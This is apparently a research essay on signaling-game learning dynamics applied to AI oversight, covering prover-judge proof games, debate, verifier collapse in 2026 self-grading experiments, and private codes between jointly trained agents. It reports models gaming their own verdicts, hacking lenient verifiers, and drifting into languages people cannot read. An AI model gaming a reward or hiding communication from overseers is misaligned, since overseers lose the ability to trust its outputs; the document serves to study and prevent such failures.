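If a strategy has a share of 20% and earns 0.9 while the average is 0.6, its share grows at a rate of 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.06 per unit of time. A strategy that earns less than the average shrinks. The share can also stand for the probability that a single learner plays the strategy. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) explains that urn learning comes to resemble a version of this equation as the number of balls grows, because each new ball changes the odds less.

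### Where shared goals aren't enough

The result for two equally likely states does not extend to cases where one state is likelier than the other. Huttegger showed in 2007 that in these cases, the replicator equation leads from some starting points to a receiver that ignores the signals and always picks the act for the likelier state.

When one state is more likely than the other, a weak correlation between signal and state may not change the receiver's best guess. Suppose the sender sends signal B 55% of the time in state 2 and 45% of the time in state 1. If the states are equally likely, B makes state 2 the better guess, with a probability of 55%. If state 1 has a prior probability of 60%, B raises the probability of state 2 only from 40% to 45%, so the receiver should still guess state 1. The receiver gains by responding to B only if B is more than 1.5 times as likely in state 2 as in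 state 1. Below that ratio, the sender has little reason to make its signals more informative.

Having more than two states causes a different problem, even if all are equally likely. With three states, the sender may use two signals for state 1 and a single signal for both state 2 and state 3. The receiver then always gets state 1 right but has to guess between the other two, so it succeeds two thirds of the time. If the sender used one of the state 1 signals for state 3 instead, the receiver would still take it to mean state 1 and get the state wrong. The receiver has no reason to reinterpret either signal, because both arrive only in state 1.

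Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, analyze urn learning for any number of equally likely states and signals. They prove that the expected payoff rises on average and eventually settles, but it may settle below the maximum. Each flawed code like the one above has a positive probability of being the final outcome. Pawlowitsch found in 2008 that the replicator equation can also get stuck below the maximum payoff.

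Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, measured how often urn learning fails to produce a good code. After a million plays, it had failed in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. More plays helped little. With four states, 19 of 100 runs still had no good code after 100 million plays. Even so, the players always did better than chance.

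In the three-state game, the players reached a perfect code less often as the states' probabilities became more unequal. They reached one in 92 of 100 runs when the states were equally likely, 69 when the probabilities were 40%, 30% and 30%, and 12 when they were 60%, 20% and 20%. When one state had a probability of 80%, they never reached one.

These failures depend on the learning rule. Shearer proves in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* that a different form of reinforcement, based on a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, always reaches an optimal code if there are as many signals as states, no matter how many states there are or how probable each one is. So a developer can't infer from the payoffs alone which equilibrium a training run will reach.

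### A basin boundary in the proof game

The proof game resembles the two-state game with unequal odds. When 60% of answers are right, accepting every answer is a good default. As before, the judge has no reason to abandon that default until more than one third of right answers come with proofs.

The replicator equation shows what happens on either side of that threshold. Let p be the share of right answers that come with proofs and q the probability that the judge accepts an answer without one, and assume it always accepts an answer with a proof. For a right answer, attaching a proof raises the prover's chance of acceptance from q to 1. For the judge, accepting answers without proofs instead of rejecting them changes its accuracy by 0.6(1 − p) − 0.4, which equals 0.6(⅓ − p). With only two strategies on each side, the equations are:

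rate of change of p = p(1 − p) × 0.6(1 − q)

rate of change of q = q(1 − q) × 0.6(⅓ − p)

The first rate is never negative, so proofs become more common as long as the judge rejects some answers that lack them. The second is positive while p is below one third, so the judge also becomes more willing to accept answers without proofs. If p passes one third before q reaches 1, the judge becomes less willing to accept such answers, and the game ends at the separating equilibrium. If q reaches 1 first, the prover no longer gains from proofs, p stops rising, and the game ends in pooling.

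Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives the path that p and q follow together. Along any path, q is proportional to p^(1/3) × (1 − p)^(2/3). The boundary between the two basins of attraction is the path on which q would reach 1 exactly when p reaches one third:

q = 1.89 × p^(1/3) × (1 − p)^(2/3)

If p starts below one third and q starts above this curve, the game ends in pooling. For example, when 1% of right answers initially come with proofs, the game ends in pooling if the judge initially accepts more than 40% of answers without proofs. When 10% initially come with proofs, the judge must initially accept more than 82% for the game to end in pooling.

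### What a small cost of proving does

In the pooling outcome, the prover gets the same payoff with or without a proof, so p can drift. If random variation in training pushes p above one third, the judge starts rejecting answers without proofs, and the game moves to the separating equilibrium. Pooling is therefore not very stable when giving a proof doesn't reduce the prover's payoff.

But producing a proof usually has some drawback for the prover. The prover may face a penalty for long outputs, or it may sometimes spoil a right answer by botching the proof. Suppose each proof reduces the prover's payoff by 0.05, where acceptance is worth 1. The prover then gains from attaching a proof only if the judge rejects more than 5% of the answers without one. If the judge accepts everything, each proof slightly lowers the prover's payoff, so training gradually removes any proofs that appear by chance.

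The cost also makes the barrier higher. Without it, any p above one third is enough to escape from pooling, but with it, p starts to fall as soon as a chance burst of proofs ends, and the judge has to start rejecting at least 5% of unproved answers before p drops back below one third. Solving the equations with the cost included shows that p has to jump to about 48% if the judge currently accepts 99% of unproved answers, and to about 60% if it accepts 99.9%. The jump has to be larger in the second case because the judge takes longer to reach 5% rejection, and the prover drops more proofs in that time.

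The separating equilibrium easily remains stable despite the cost, because a prover facing a strict judge gets 0.95 with a proof and nothing without one. The cost therefore makes both outcomes stable and makes chance less likely to correct a bad start.

Models of education as a job-market signal show a similar pattern. Huttegger and colleagues report that in one such model, the equilibrium in which nobody signals is always stable under the replicator equation. The separating equilibrium is also stable when schooling is costly enough for it to exist, but surprisingly few starting points in simulations led to it. Many led instead to a hybrid equilibrium, in which senders signal honestly only some of the time and receivers respond only some of the time. The equilibrium with fake proofs described earlier, where the judge accepts 30% of proofs, is a hybrid.

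### A reinforcement learner as adviser

Urns and replicator equations are far simpler than the methods that train AI systems. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which is closer to those methods, in Crawford and Sobel's game, where the sender wants the receiver's estimate of θ to exceed the truth by the bias b. In the simulations, θ takes one of 21 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and there are 21 possible messages.

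The sender uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimated payoff for every pair of value and message. After each message, the algorithm moves the estimate for that pair a small part of the way (5% in the simulations) towards the payoff just received. It chooses messages at random, strongly favouring those with higher estimates, and the randomness declines over time to a low level. The receiver, which doesn't learn, knows the sender's current policy, including how often the sender experiments, and always makes the best estimate given the message.

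When b is 0, the sender and receiver want the same thing, and babbling breaks down much as it does with urns. Suppose the sender starts by choosing messages at random, so the receiver always estimates 0.5. Random error then makes one message look slightly better than the others when θ is 0.8, so the sender uses it slightly more often there. The receiver's estimate on hearing that message moves slightly towards 0.8. This raises the payoff from sending it when θ is 0.8 and lowers it when θ is 0.1, so the sender uses the message even more in the first case and less in the second.

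Calvano and colleagues prove that, if the remaining randomness is low enough, learning can settle only on equilibria that meet three conditions. Values that share a message must be adjacent. The middle value must have a message to itself. If values are grouped by message, neighbouring groups may differ in size by at most one.

These conditions set a minimum on how much the receiver learns. With 21 values, the worst code they permit gives the middle value its own message and divides the values on each side into groups of one, two, three and four, with one message per group. The receiver guesses the middle of the group indicated by the message. Its average squared error, measured in steps between neighbouring values, is 0.71, compared with 36.7 under babbling. Even the worst code eliminates 98% of the error, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of values grows.

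In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, the final codes eliminated between 98.0% and 99.5% of the error. Runs that started from full revelation did slightly better, but none stayed fully revealing. This happens because the sender experiments with random messages. A receiver that accounts for this randomness shifts its estimates towards 0.5. When θ is 0.1, for example, the estimate is too high, and if the shift is large enough, the sender gains by sending the message for a lower value. Such exaggeration merges the values near the two ends into groups. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the randomness very slowly, the algorithm nearly always reached full revelation.

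### Cycles when interests differ

However, Calvano and colleagues prove that learning cannot settle on any of the game's equilibria when b is larger than half the distance between neighbouring values. This includes babbling as well as the equilibria with intervals.

Every equilibrium of the biased game groups values together, so it needs fewer messages than there are available. If a message is left over, the sender sends it only by accident, so it carries no information and the receiver responds with an estimate of about 0.5. That estimate is ideal for a sender whose θ is a little below 0.5, so this sender starts using the spare message and breaks the equilibrium. If the sender instead spreads a group over several interchangeable messages, small differences between those messages grow, as they do under babbling.

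In simulations with b at 0.1 and 0.2, high values of θ instead share messages permanently. Below a cut-off, almost every value has its own message at any given moment, but the message assigned to each value keeps changing. The sender learns to exaggerate by using the message that belongs to the next value up. As the sender does this for all the lower values, the message for the lowest value falls out of use. The receiver comes to respond to that message with an estimate near 0.5, and the sender starts using it for values near the middle. Calvano and colleagues compare the pattern to an escalator.

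On average, both players do better in these cycles than in the best static equilibrium, which is poor because it has only two intervals at either level of bias in Crawford and Sobel's continuous game. Exaggeration does little harm in the cycles because the receiver always knows how much the sender is currently exaggerating and corrects for it. Huttegger and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which sender and receiver have completely opposed interests. No equilibrium of that game conveys any information, but play under the replicator equation never settles on one, and the signals carry some information as the strategies keep changing.

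This result is hard for a developer to use for two reasons. First, reducing the randomness slowly helps when interests are aligned but lowers the sender's payoff when they aren't, so the best schedule depends on a bias that the developer may not know. Second, training that cycles has no natural stopping point. If the judge is frozen while the sender keeps training, the sender will soon stop using the code the judge has learned.

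The assumption that the receiver can keep up with the sender is also strong. Calvano and colleagues show that their results still hold when the receiver learns, as long as it learns much faster than the sender. They conjecture that if the receiver lagged behind, it would get less information, and the cycles might widen or collapse into babbling.

This learning process also does not help a judge whose prover can offer only words and always wants acceptance. If the judge happens to favour one phrase, the prover uses it for both right and wrong answers, so the phrase never becomes informative. By contrast, even in the biased version of Crawford and Sobel's game, a sender with a higher θ wants a higher estimate. This overlap of interests makes small correlations grow.

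### When both sides learn

In simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2023), which Calvano and colleagues cite, the sender and receiver are both reinforcement learners, and the sender again conveys a substantial amount of information. The receiver therefore does not need to know the sender's policy for informative communication to emerge, at least in a game this simple.

In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) got a different result with neural networks. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each knew its own value for each item but not the other's. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and got nothing if they ran out of time. In some versions the agents could see each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. In others they could exchange only strings of arbitrary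 symbols, which were cheap talk.

Agents that earned only their own reward did not use the symbols to communicate. They obtained 75% of the best possible joint reward with the cheap-talk channel and 77% with no communication, and mostly repeated a single symbol. With both symbols and visible proposals, they obtained 87%. Agents that each earned the sum of both agents' rewards did use the symbols to communicate, and obtained 99% with cheap talk, compared with 95% without communication.

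Cao and colleagues say this agrees with Crawford and Sobel's theory, which they read as ruling out communication once interests differ by a finite amount. But the theory rules it out only when the difference is large, and a small difference leaves partly informative equilibria. A more likely explanation is that an agent in this game has reason to exaggerate how much it wants almost everything, whereas Crawford and Sobel's sender wants to exaggerate only by a fixed amount. Cao and colleagues also suggest that the agents might have learned to use cheap talk if they had remembered earlier rounds and could punish lies.

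The selfish agents negotiated well with binding messages and ignored non-binding ones. In oversight games, a prover and judge with opposed interests may likewise learn to use proofs while the prover's unsupported claims remain uninformative.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

A no-regret learning algorithm guarantees that a player's average regret per round shrinks towards zero in any game, however the other players behave. Regret is how much more the player would have scored by changing its past play in some simple way. External regret compares the player's actual score with what it would have scored by using the best single action in every round. Internal regret compares the actual score with what the player would have scored by replacing one action with another every time it used the first.

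*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to debate. If both players have low internal regret, their play over time approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which neither gains by deviating from the action assigned to it. For example, drivers do best by obeying traffic lights because a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to stop, and one who sees red expects it to go. Low external regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

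Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the guarantee doesn't determine which equilibrium learning will reach. In the proof game, neither player has any regret in the pooling outcome, the separating outcome, or a history that alternates between the two.

The guarantee is more useful for debates with a fixed judge and opposed payoffs. If neither debater has external regret, their average score approaches the score that all equilibria of the game share. If only honest answers can achieve that score, low regret is enough to make false answers rare.

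Debaters choose among so many possible statements that standard algorithms, which have to consider each one, can't be used. Chen and colleagues assume that a player can call on an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. But no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret if the oracle gives the exact best reply, because an opponent can exploit its predictability. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, regret after T rounds with N possible statements grows in proportion to √(T ln N). This is manageable because ln N grows only in proportion to the length of the statements.

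In small experiments with language-model debaters, Chen and colleagues found that adding noise to the feedback improved debate outcomes in some settings. But the guarantee assumes an oracle that always finds the best reply, and a language model isn't one. The best reply to an obfuscated argument might be to point out a flaw that no available model can find.

### Who experiments and who adapts faster

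Experimentation often gets learners out of bad equilibria if it is large enough. Barrett tried an urn rule with unreliable memory, which multiplied each ball count by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 after every play. All the runs with three, four and eight states then approached perfect codes. Merely adding noise to the sender's signals didn't help, because it left the accumulated counts in place. With four states, removing a ball after each failure also raised the share of successful runs from 78% to 99%. With eight states, the same penalty made the results worse, because early failures were so common that they wiped out what the players had learned.

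*Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (Fox, Touri and Shamma, 2013) models a finite population of players who copy whoever is most successful and occasionally change their code at random. If these changes are rare enough, the population spends almost all its time using efficient codes over the very long run. However, the rarer the changes, the longer the population may take to escape from a bad code. The result also relies on every player benefiting from better communication, which isn't true of a prover with wrong answers.

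The equilibrium depends on how often receivers mutate, meaning that they switch strategy at random, relative to senders. Huttegger and colleagues describe a two-state game in which one state is more likely than the other. If receivers mutate at least as often as senders, almost all starting points lead to a working code. If receivers mutate much less often, the outcome in which they ignore the signals becomes stable.

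The proof game has a similar asymmetry. A prover's experiments help only if they produce proofs for more than a third of right answers, but a judge can change the prover's incentives with much less experimentation. Suppose the judge rejects a random 10% of answers without proofs and accepts everything else. A proof then raises the prover's payoff by 0.1, which exceeds its cost of 0.05, so training makes proofs more common. Once more than a third of right answers have proofs, the judge gains by rejecting every answer without one. Until then, the random rejections lower its accuracy only from 60% to 58%.

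Having the judge adapt faster than the sender is an advantage in Calvano and colleagues' model, but it can be a disadvantage in the proof game. The table shows how willing the judge must initially be to accept answers without proofs for the game to end in pooling. It again assumes that 60% of answers are right and that sending a proof doesn't reduce the sender's payoff.

| Right answers with proofs at the start | Judge learns 10 times slower | Same speed | Judge learns 10 times faster |
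|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | above 91% | above 40% | above 0.01% |
| 10% | above 98% | above 82% | above 13% |
| 20% | above 99.5% | above 95% | above 61% |

A judge that learns fast begins to accept all answers without proofs, because most of them are right, before the prover has learned to supply proofs. A judge that starts out strict and learns slowly stays strict long enough for the prover to learn to supply them. If only 40% of answers are right, fast learning helps again, because the judge soon learns to reject answers without proofs, and the prover can then get its right answers accepted only by proving them.

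## Do verifiers trained alongside their generators stop telling right from wrong?

In several experiments published in 2026, verifiers trained alongside their generators stopped telling right from wrong. Most of these experiments used a single language model to both write and grade answers. In some cases, the grader would have received more reward by grading well, so the failure resembles the pooling outcome of the proof game. In others, the training reward was highest when the grader approved everything, so a better way of choosing among equilibria would not have helped.

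### A model paid by its own verdicts

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". A different model turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The model being trained wrote a response, answered the checklist questions about it, and earned more reward the more often it answered yes. In the simplest version, it got no reward for answering accurately.

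Over 400 training steps, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can grade, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. The model could raise its reward either by writing better responses or by answering yes more often, and training reinforced both. It was also likely to be overconfident about the kinds of response it wrote most readily, which were the ones it had to grade.

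Using the untrained model as a fixed verifier prevented the collapse but did not improve the generator, which scored 73.8% after 200 steps. A much larger separate verifier raised the score to 84.0% in the same number of steps. To make self-grading work, Dash and colleagues added examples with known correct verdicts, examples from the model's own recent responses, and a penalty for yes verdicts on responses that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0%, but those runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that these changes would prevent collapse over the 400 steps of the failed run.

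Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured how much of such a decline comes from changes in the judge. They trained an image generator that scores how well its own images match a prompt. In one version the judge shared the weights being trained, and in the other it stayed frozen. Scores on GenEval, an outside test of whether images match their prompts, fell by 9.4 points with the shared judge and by 7.6 with the frozen one. Most of the decline therefore occurred even when the judge couldn't change, because the generator learned to produce images that the judge overrated.

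The shared judge also got worse at judging. On a fixed set of good and bad examples, its chance of ranking a good one above a bad one fell from 81% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Chen and Pan had blocked the reward from training the judge directly, so the judge changed only as a side effect of training the generator. Retraining a frozen judge on its own verdicts didn't restore it for long. Over five rounds, its best correlation with outside scorers fell from 0.50 to 0.19. As a remedy, they froze the judge after a short warm-up and had outside scorers grade about one image in 16.

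### When accepting everything is a good guess

A verifier may also stop telling right from wrong when its reward depends on the truth. Luo, Fu and colleagues (*PROVE*, 2026) work out the incentive for a reviewer that earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work was correct. If a share p of the work is correct and the reviewer has seen no evidence, accepting earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting is better whenever p is above one half. The model in their experiments solved 86–87% of its tasks. At 87%, accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3.

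A reviewer that examines the evidence could earn up to 10, but a mediocre one may earn less than it would by accepting everything. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad work. When 87% of work is sound, catching errors raises its accuracy by 0.8 × 13%, or 10.4 percentage points. It loses that gain if it wrongly rejects more than 12% of the sound work. When 95% of work is sound, the limit falls to about 4%. A better generator makes careful reviewing less rewarding unless the reviewer improves too.

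The verifier may even get worse at catching wrong answers as the generator gets stronger. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, reports that one verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. When 87% of answers are sound, a verifier that rejects 17% of wrong answers is more accurate than accepting every answer only if it also rejects fewer than 2.5% of sound ones.

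Verifiers can also collapse in the opposite direction, rejecting correct answers along with wrong ones. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained models on math problems without using the correct answers. The model solved each problem many times, and they treated its most common answer as correct. They then rewarded the model, as verifier, for approving that answer and rejecting others. When they combined this reward with an existing training method, the verifier came to reject nearly everything. The model then revised every rejected answer, and its final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero.

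Pan and colleagues think this happened because solutions with the majority answer resembled each other while the rest varied widely, so the verifier learned mostly from the varied ones. Their own method gives the verifier equal numbers of both. It avoided the collapse, and the same model's accuracy as a verifier on a standard math test rose from 57% to 77%. But they also changed the reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much balancing alone helped.

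*Critique to Verify* (2025) offers some support for balancing right and wrong answers in a verifier's training data. It reports reward hacking when about 75% of the examples were wrong answers, and relatively stable training when the data was balanced. A verifier that rejects everything is right about 75% of the time on the unbalanced data but only 50% of the time on the balanced data, where any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improves its reward.

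### Middle scores and empty answers

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to score them in pairs. They ran tests to see which programs worked, and the model received a reward of 1 for writing a program that passed every test. As verifier, it gave each program a score v between 0 and 1, and its reward was higher the closer v was to the correct label y, which is 1 for a working program and 0 for any other. They describe two ways this training can collapse but don't give the size of either.

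In one case, the verifier gives every program a score of about 0.5. Singh and colleagues explain this as a safe way to avoid being very wrong, but their formula doesn't fully support that explanation. Without their remedy, the reward for each score is 1 − |v − y|, where v is the score and y is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0.5 therefore always earns 0.5. If the verifier thinks a program is 70% likely to work, a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average, so a verifier with any idea which programs work should give scores of 0 or 1. The incentive is weak, though, when the verifier is barely better than guessing. At 55% confidence, it gains only 0.05 on average by doing so.

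The proposed remedy is to give the verifier no reward unless its score is within 0.2 of the truth. A score of 0.5 then gets no reward, while a verifier that is 55% confident in an answer has an expected reward of 0.55 if it commits to that answer.

In the other collapse, the model writes empty or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to grade. Training wouldn't push a separate generator toward this, since an empty program earns it nothing. But here both rewards train the same weights. Suppose the two rewards count equally, and on hard problems the model averages 0.1 for its programs and 0.7 for its verdicts, a total of 0.8. If it wrote empty programs and judged them all correctly, it would earn 0 for the programs and 1 for the verdicts, which is a higher total. Perfect programs with perfect verdicts would earn 2, but the model can't yet write perfect programs for these problems.

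To prevent this, Singh and colleagues train the verifier only on pairs that include at least one working program, so it no longer gets any reward from empty programs. With both remedies, the model's first-attempt success rate on one programming benchmark was 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs. Training the verifier on the generator's current programs also worked better than training it on programs collected beforehand. Joint training can therefore improve both the generator and the verifier when tests determine which programs are correct.

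### Checks that every answer passes

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve science problems and to write checks for the solutions, such as working backwards from the result. A separate, fixed model applied each check. After a first stage with about 4,000 labelled problems, training continued without labels. Each solution's reward was the share of checks it passed, and solutions passing at least 80% counted as right. A check was rewarded for rejecting the other solutions, but only if it accepted every solution that counted as right.

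Under these rewards, the model increasingly wrote similar, simple checks, such as whether the answer had the correct format. If every solution passes every check, all solutions earn the same reward, so the model can't learn which are better. The measured harm was small. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions, the model scored 61.6% before training, 63.1% after training without the remedy, and 64.1% after training with it, so the remedy gained two questions.

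That remedy gives checks an extra reward for differing from one another in meaning and for staying close enough to the average check to remain on topic. The extra reward doesn't depend on accuracy, so a set of unrelated but trivial checks could also earn the bonus for variety.

He et al. argue that the unmodified reward is close to its maximum when all checks are trivial, but their argument simplifies the reward to the share of solutions that pass. Under the full rule, trivial checks and accurate checks can both be self-sustaining. If all the other checks are trivial, every solution counts as right, so a serious check cannot earn reward by rejecting wrong ones. If all the other checks are accurate, wrong solutions fail, and a trivial check earns nothing because it lets them through.

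The outcome then depends on where training starts, which may be why the labelled stage matters. When He and colleagues skipped that stage, the model scored 58.1% on the same test, lower than before training.

### Bad equilibrium or bad objective?

A collapse comes from a bad equilibrium if the verifier could earn at least as much at an informative outcome but has no reason to move there on its own. It comes from a bad objective if the uninformative outcome earns the highest reward the system can reach. The table sorts the cases this way.

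| | What determines the verifier's reward | Uninformative outcome | Can an informative outcome pay more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Its own yes verdicts | Approves everything | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Whether the work was correct | Accepts everything | Yes, if it can judge the evidence well |
| Pan and colleagues | The majority answer | Rejects everything | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues, middle scores | Test results | Scores everything 0.5 | Yes |
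| Singh and colleagues, empty programs | Test results | Grades only empty programs | Not while problems are too hard |
| He and colleagues | Which solutions pass most checks | Passes everything | Yes |

A verifier with any information gains by leaving the middle-score collapse, so the collapse isn't strictly an equilibrium and is closer to a point where learning stalls. Accepting everything is the best policy for Luo and colleagues' reviewer only until the reviewer can obtain and judge the evidence.

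A developer with some labelled examples can test for a bad objective by comparing the reward an accurate verifier would get with the reward the collapsed one gets. For further evidence, the developer can start training with an accurate verifier, which should lose its accuracy if the reward favours approving everything but keep it if it is at a stable informative equilibrium.

Freezing the verifier also helps identify the cause of a decline. Only the generator can then adapt, so any remaining decline can't come from the two failing to coordinate. By this test, the 7.6-point drop with Chen and Pan's frozen judge came from a bad objective. But a decline that stops when the verifier is frozen could still have come from a bad objective. The objective was bad in Dash and colleagues' experiment, yet freezing the verifier stopped the decline because the model could no longer raise its reward by changing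 its verdicts.

The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a program had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which features of the request had mattered, so they could measure the true quality of each explanation. One fixed verifier did not penalize irrelevant reasons, and the model learned to cite nearly everything. Its reward from that verifier reached 0.94 while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. When they trained the same starting model on the exact measure instead, true quality rose to 0.87.

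A bad objective may do no visible harm in a small trial. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training on self-assessed reward was stable with 128 problems or fewer but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. It explains that the model settles on an answer to each problem more slowly when there are more problems, while a drift towards shared answers grows at the same rate however many there are. With more problems, the drift therefore has more time to grow before the model settles.

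### Would an opponent prevent these collapses?

None of these experiments includes an opponent that gains by exposing errors, as a debater does. An opponent with opposed payoffs would remove the incentive behind always-yes collapse. Suppose one model plays Alice, Bob and the judge. If the judge becomes more lenient towards Alice, her reward rises and Bob's falls by the same amount, so the model's combined reward doesn't change. In Dash and colleagues' training, an undeserved yes raised the model's reward, and there was no opponent whose reward fell to offset the gain.

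An opponent can also point out errors that the judge would have missed, which makes careful judging more rewarding. But this works only if the judge considers the opponent's points, and Demski's trusting judge had little reason to because Alice was nearly always right. A developer can prevent this by giving the right side to Alice in half the debates and Bob in the other half, but only on questions with known answers.

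*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) gives some theoretical support for including an adversary. In its model, one system searches for evidence and another decides whether that evidence is good enough to answer from. A helpful searcher tries to get its evidence accepted, while an adversarial one looks for evidence that is sufficient but so difficult that the other system wrongly rejects it. Without the adversary, the equilibrium is trivial and involves only the easiest evidence. With the adversary, the answering system can do better by accepting harder evidence, if it uses that evidence accurately enough. But this adversary gains from the other system's mistakes, so it is more like the sneaky prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game than a debater who exposes an opponent's mistakes.

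The damage that Chen and Pan found with a frozen judge could also occur in debate. Their generator learned to make images that the judge overrated, and a debater might similarly learn to make arguments that its judge overrates. If the judge can't follow the opponent's objection, both debaters have reason to use such arguments.

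## Can a judge and debaters trained together drift into a private code?

A judge and debaters trained together can drift into a private code because their rewards don't depend on what the messages mean to anyone else. Networks that share a goal have developed such codes in several experiments. Debaters with opposed payoffs have less reason to build one, but some kinds of code could still survive between them.

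### Swapping two words

Suppose half the answers are right, the debater knows which ones, and both the debater and the judge score 1 for a correct verdict. The debater opens every message with "clearly" or "plainly", which mean nearly the same thing in English. If it uses "clearly" for right answers and "plainly" for wrong ones, and the judge accepts an answer when it sees "clearly" and rejects it when it sees "plainly", every verdict is correct.

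If both players swap the two words in their strategies, each answer gets the same verdict as before, so the payoffs don't change. If a player could gain by departing from the new code, they could have gained under the old one by making the same departure with the words swapped back. The old code was an equilibrium, so the new one is too. The argument holds for any relabelling of messages that have no fixed meaning. With ten possible answers and one word for each, there are 3,628,800 equally good codes.

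Accidents early in training decide which code a pair learns. Both players are then rational to keep it, even though it is arbitrary, as Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) note of Lewis's signaling game in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*. A debater from one run and a judge from another share the two-word code only half the time. Otherwise the judge gets every answer wrong, so on average it does no better than guessing. Garrido-Merchán concludes that independent runs will generally produce incompatible languages. In zero-sum debates with a fixed judge, by contrast, a developer can pair Alice from one run with Bob from another and still have an equilibrium.

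A language model already knows English, so it doesn't need to invent a code. But the task reward doesn't require it to keep using English, because if a word's meaning changes for both players at once, their rewards stay the same. A private code can even earn a higher reward than ordinary language if it lets the speaker get around a limit on what it may send.

### Picking words to signal the answer

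Selective rationalization is a method for showing which words a classifier's prediction is based on. One network, the generator, reads a text and selects a few words. A second network, the predictor, receives only those words and predicts the label. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) trained the two together on beer reviews. Both networks minimised the error in the predicted rating, plus penalties for selecting many words and for scattering them. When the generator selected 14% of the words to explain ratings of a beer's appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance.

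However, the training objective doesn't require the selected words to explain anything. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a generator that selects the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then get every label right from a single word that has nothing to do with beer.

Their experiments showed something similar. They reduced the ratings to positive or negative and had the generator predict the label before selecting words. With 10% of the words selected, the predictor's accuracy rose from 82.1% under Lei and colleagues' design to 87.1%, almost as high as with the full text. But the share of selected words that matched the human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. In one review that called a beer "pretty gross", the generator skipped that phrase and selected a full stop, "looks", and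 "no" twice.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a more extreme case with images of handwritten digits. The selector could reveal only one of the 784 pixels in each image, yet the predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a predictor that saw whole images. One pixel can't show which digit someone wrote, so the selector was recognising the digit itself and using the pixel's position to send the answer.

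Jethani and colleagues exposed the code with a separate evaluator, which they trained to identify digits from random selections of pixels. It had never seen the selector's choices, and its accuracy on them was 11.4%, close to chance. They warn that an evaluator trained on the selector's own choices would learn the code. Likewise, a developer who trains a new judge on the debaters' transcripts could get high accuracy and wrongly conclude that the arguments are sound.

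The code also maximized the training objective. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many features as labels, the objective is highest when the selector reveals at most one feature. To prevent this, they also trained the predictor on random selections, so that it couldn't adapt to the selector. The predictor's accuracy was then 93.8%, and the evaluator's was 86.7%. The remaining gap may mean that the selector still exploited some of the predictor's errors.

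### When ordinary words change their meaning

Agents that start with human language can also lose that language during training, which researchers call language drift. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this in a translation game. One agent translated French image captions into English, and a second translated the English into German. After both had learned to translate, further training rewarded the first agent when the second assigned a high probability to the correct German, but it did not reward good English.

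Lee and colleagues scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" five more times. The second agent still produced the German for "an older man". In one run, the agents used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of 35 captions, though the word never had that meaning in their training data.

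Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested whether people could still understand agents that had been trained together. A speaker described one of two similar pictures, and a listener had to pick the right one. The table shows how often the listener picked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| How the speaker learned | With the listener it trained with | With people |
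|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then task reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the caption model | 79% | 69% |
| Fixed caption model, with task reward for choosing among its captions | 83% | 86% |

Task reward improved the caption-trained speaker's results with its partner but made it much harder for people to understand.

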